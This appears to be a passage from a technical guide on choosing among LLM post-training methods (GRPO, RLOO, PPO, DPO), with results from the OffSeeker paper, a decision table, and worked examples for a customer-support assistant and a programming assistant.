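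Group methods provide a training signal only when responses to the same prompt get different scores. If the policy solves a problem 20% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer about 17% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, this rises to 92%, so most of the generated responses provide no signal.

RLOO and GRPO also weight problems differently. If one attempt in eight is correct, that attempt's advantage is 1.00 in RLOO and 2.65 in GRPO. If four are correct, each correct attempt gets 0.57 in RLOO and 1.00 in GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it puts relatively more weight on problems the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. For long tasks, PPO's value model may still be worth using.

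### What recent systems use

Many recent systems combine offline and online training. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the training methods of eight earlier systems for web research. Six used offline training followed by online reinforcement learning, as Tülu 3 did, one used only offline training, and one used only online training. The list covers systems with published methods, so it doesn't show how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their newest closed models.

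OffSeeker used only SFT and DPO. Its 8-billion-parameter SFT model attempted each research task several times, and another model scored the attempts. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave about 21,000 preference pairs. DPO then improved the model on all six benchmarks, by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Compared with WebExplorer-8B, which was trained with online reinforcement learning, OffSeeker did better on three benchmarks and worse on the other three. The two systems had different training data, so this isn't a controlled test of the two approaches, but it is evidence that offline training can be competitive.

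The benefit of online training varied greatly among the other systems in the same paper. Reinforcement learning raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2's score on a Chinese web-browsing benchmark from 28.3 to 44.1, while the 9-billion-parameter DeepDive's score went from 15.7 to 15.1.

Online training is also expensive when each attempt uses paid services. Zhou and colleagues spent about $350 on search fees for 50 steps of GRPO, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes. Collecting data for the offline method also required paid web searches, but the results could be reused without further search fees.

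### A decision procedure

The choice should depend first on where the reward comes from, then on where the responses come from and how much new ones cost to produce.

| Situation | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| A program can check answers, and the policy sometimes succeeds | GRPO or RLOO |
| A program can check answers, but the policy almost never succeeds | SFT on correct solutions, or easier problems |
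| The preference pairs came from the policy or a close relative | Offline DPO |
| The preference pairs came from very different models | SFT on the preferred responses, then DPO; new pairs if the budget allows |
| A reward model agrees well with people on the policy's new responses | Iterative DPO |
| Generating or scoring a response is expensive | One large batch of the policy's own responses, then DPO |
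| Iterative DPO still leaves a useful gap, and the team can tune reinforcement learning | RLOO, or PPO if credit for individual steps matters |

Suppose a company is building a customer-support assistant from an 8-billion-parameter SFT model and has 20,000 human comparisons between that model's responses. No program can decide whether a reply is helpful. The company has one machine with eight 80 GB GPUs, or 640 GB in total. DPO's networks would take 144 GB and PPO's 288 GB, so either would fit before allowing for activations and the generation cache. DPO has the advantage here because it is much quicker to run and tune, and the comparisons already come from the model being trained.

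The company should run DPO first, starting with β = 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, and ask people to compare its outputs with the SFT model's without knowing which model wrote which. If the two models were equally good, 400 comparisons, excluding ties, would split 55% to 45% or wider only about 5% of the time, so a smaller lead is weak evidence of improvement.

If DPO wins, the next step is to train a reward model on the original comparisons and test it on a few hundred new pairs from the DPO policy. If the reward model agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, a round of iterative DPO is worth trying. If its accuracy is close to chance, the money is better spent on human labels for the new pairs. The company can repeat this until a round no longer improves the human ratings. PPO makes sense only if the remaining gain justifies another large network and a longer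 search for good settings.

**A programming assistant.** Suppose a team has a 7-billion-parameter model and 10,000 programming problems with reliable tests. The model solves 20% of the problems on its first attempt. With eight attempts per problem, about 83% of groups will contain both a success and a failure, so most groups will provide a training signal for GRPO or RLOO. The team should keep some tests out of training to catch programs that exploit gaps in the others.

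The team should also fine-tune a copy of the model on its own correct programs as a baseline. In the 2024 experiments, PPO did no better than supervised training for models of this size, and a newer algorithm might not do better on new problems. If the first-attempt success rate were 1%, the team would need correct solutions or easier problems before starting online training.

Online training becomes more expensive if each attempt needs paid web searches. At OffSeeker's rates, 1,000 steps of GRPO would cost about $7,000 in search fees and take two to three weeks. A cheaper first experiment would be to collect one batch of attempts and train on the best and worst with DPO. A short online run starting from the DPO-trained model would then show whether fresh attempts improve it enough to justify the extra cost.
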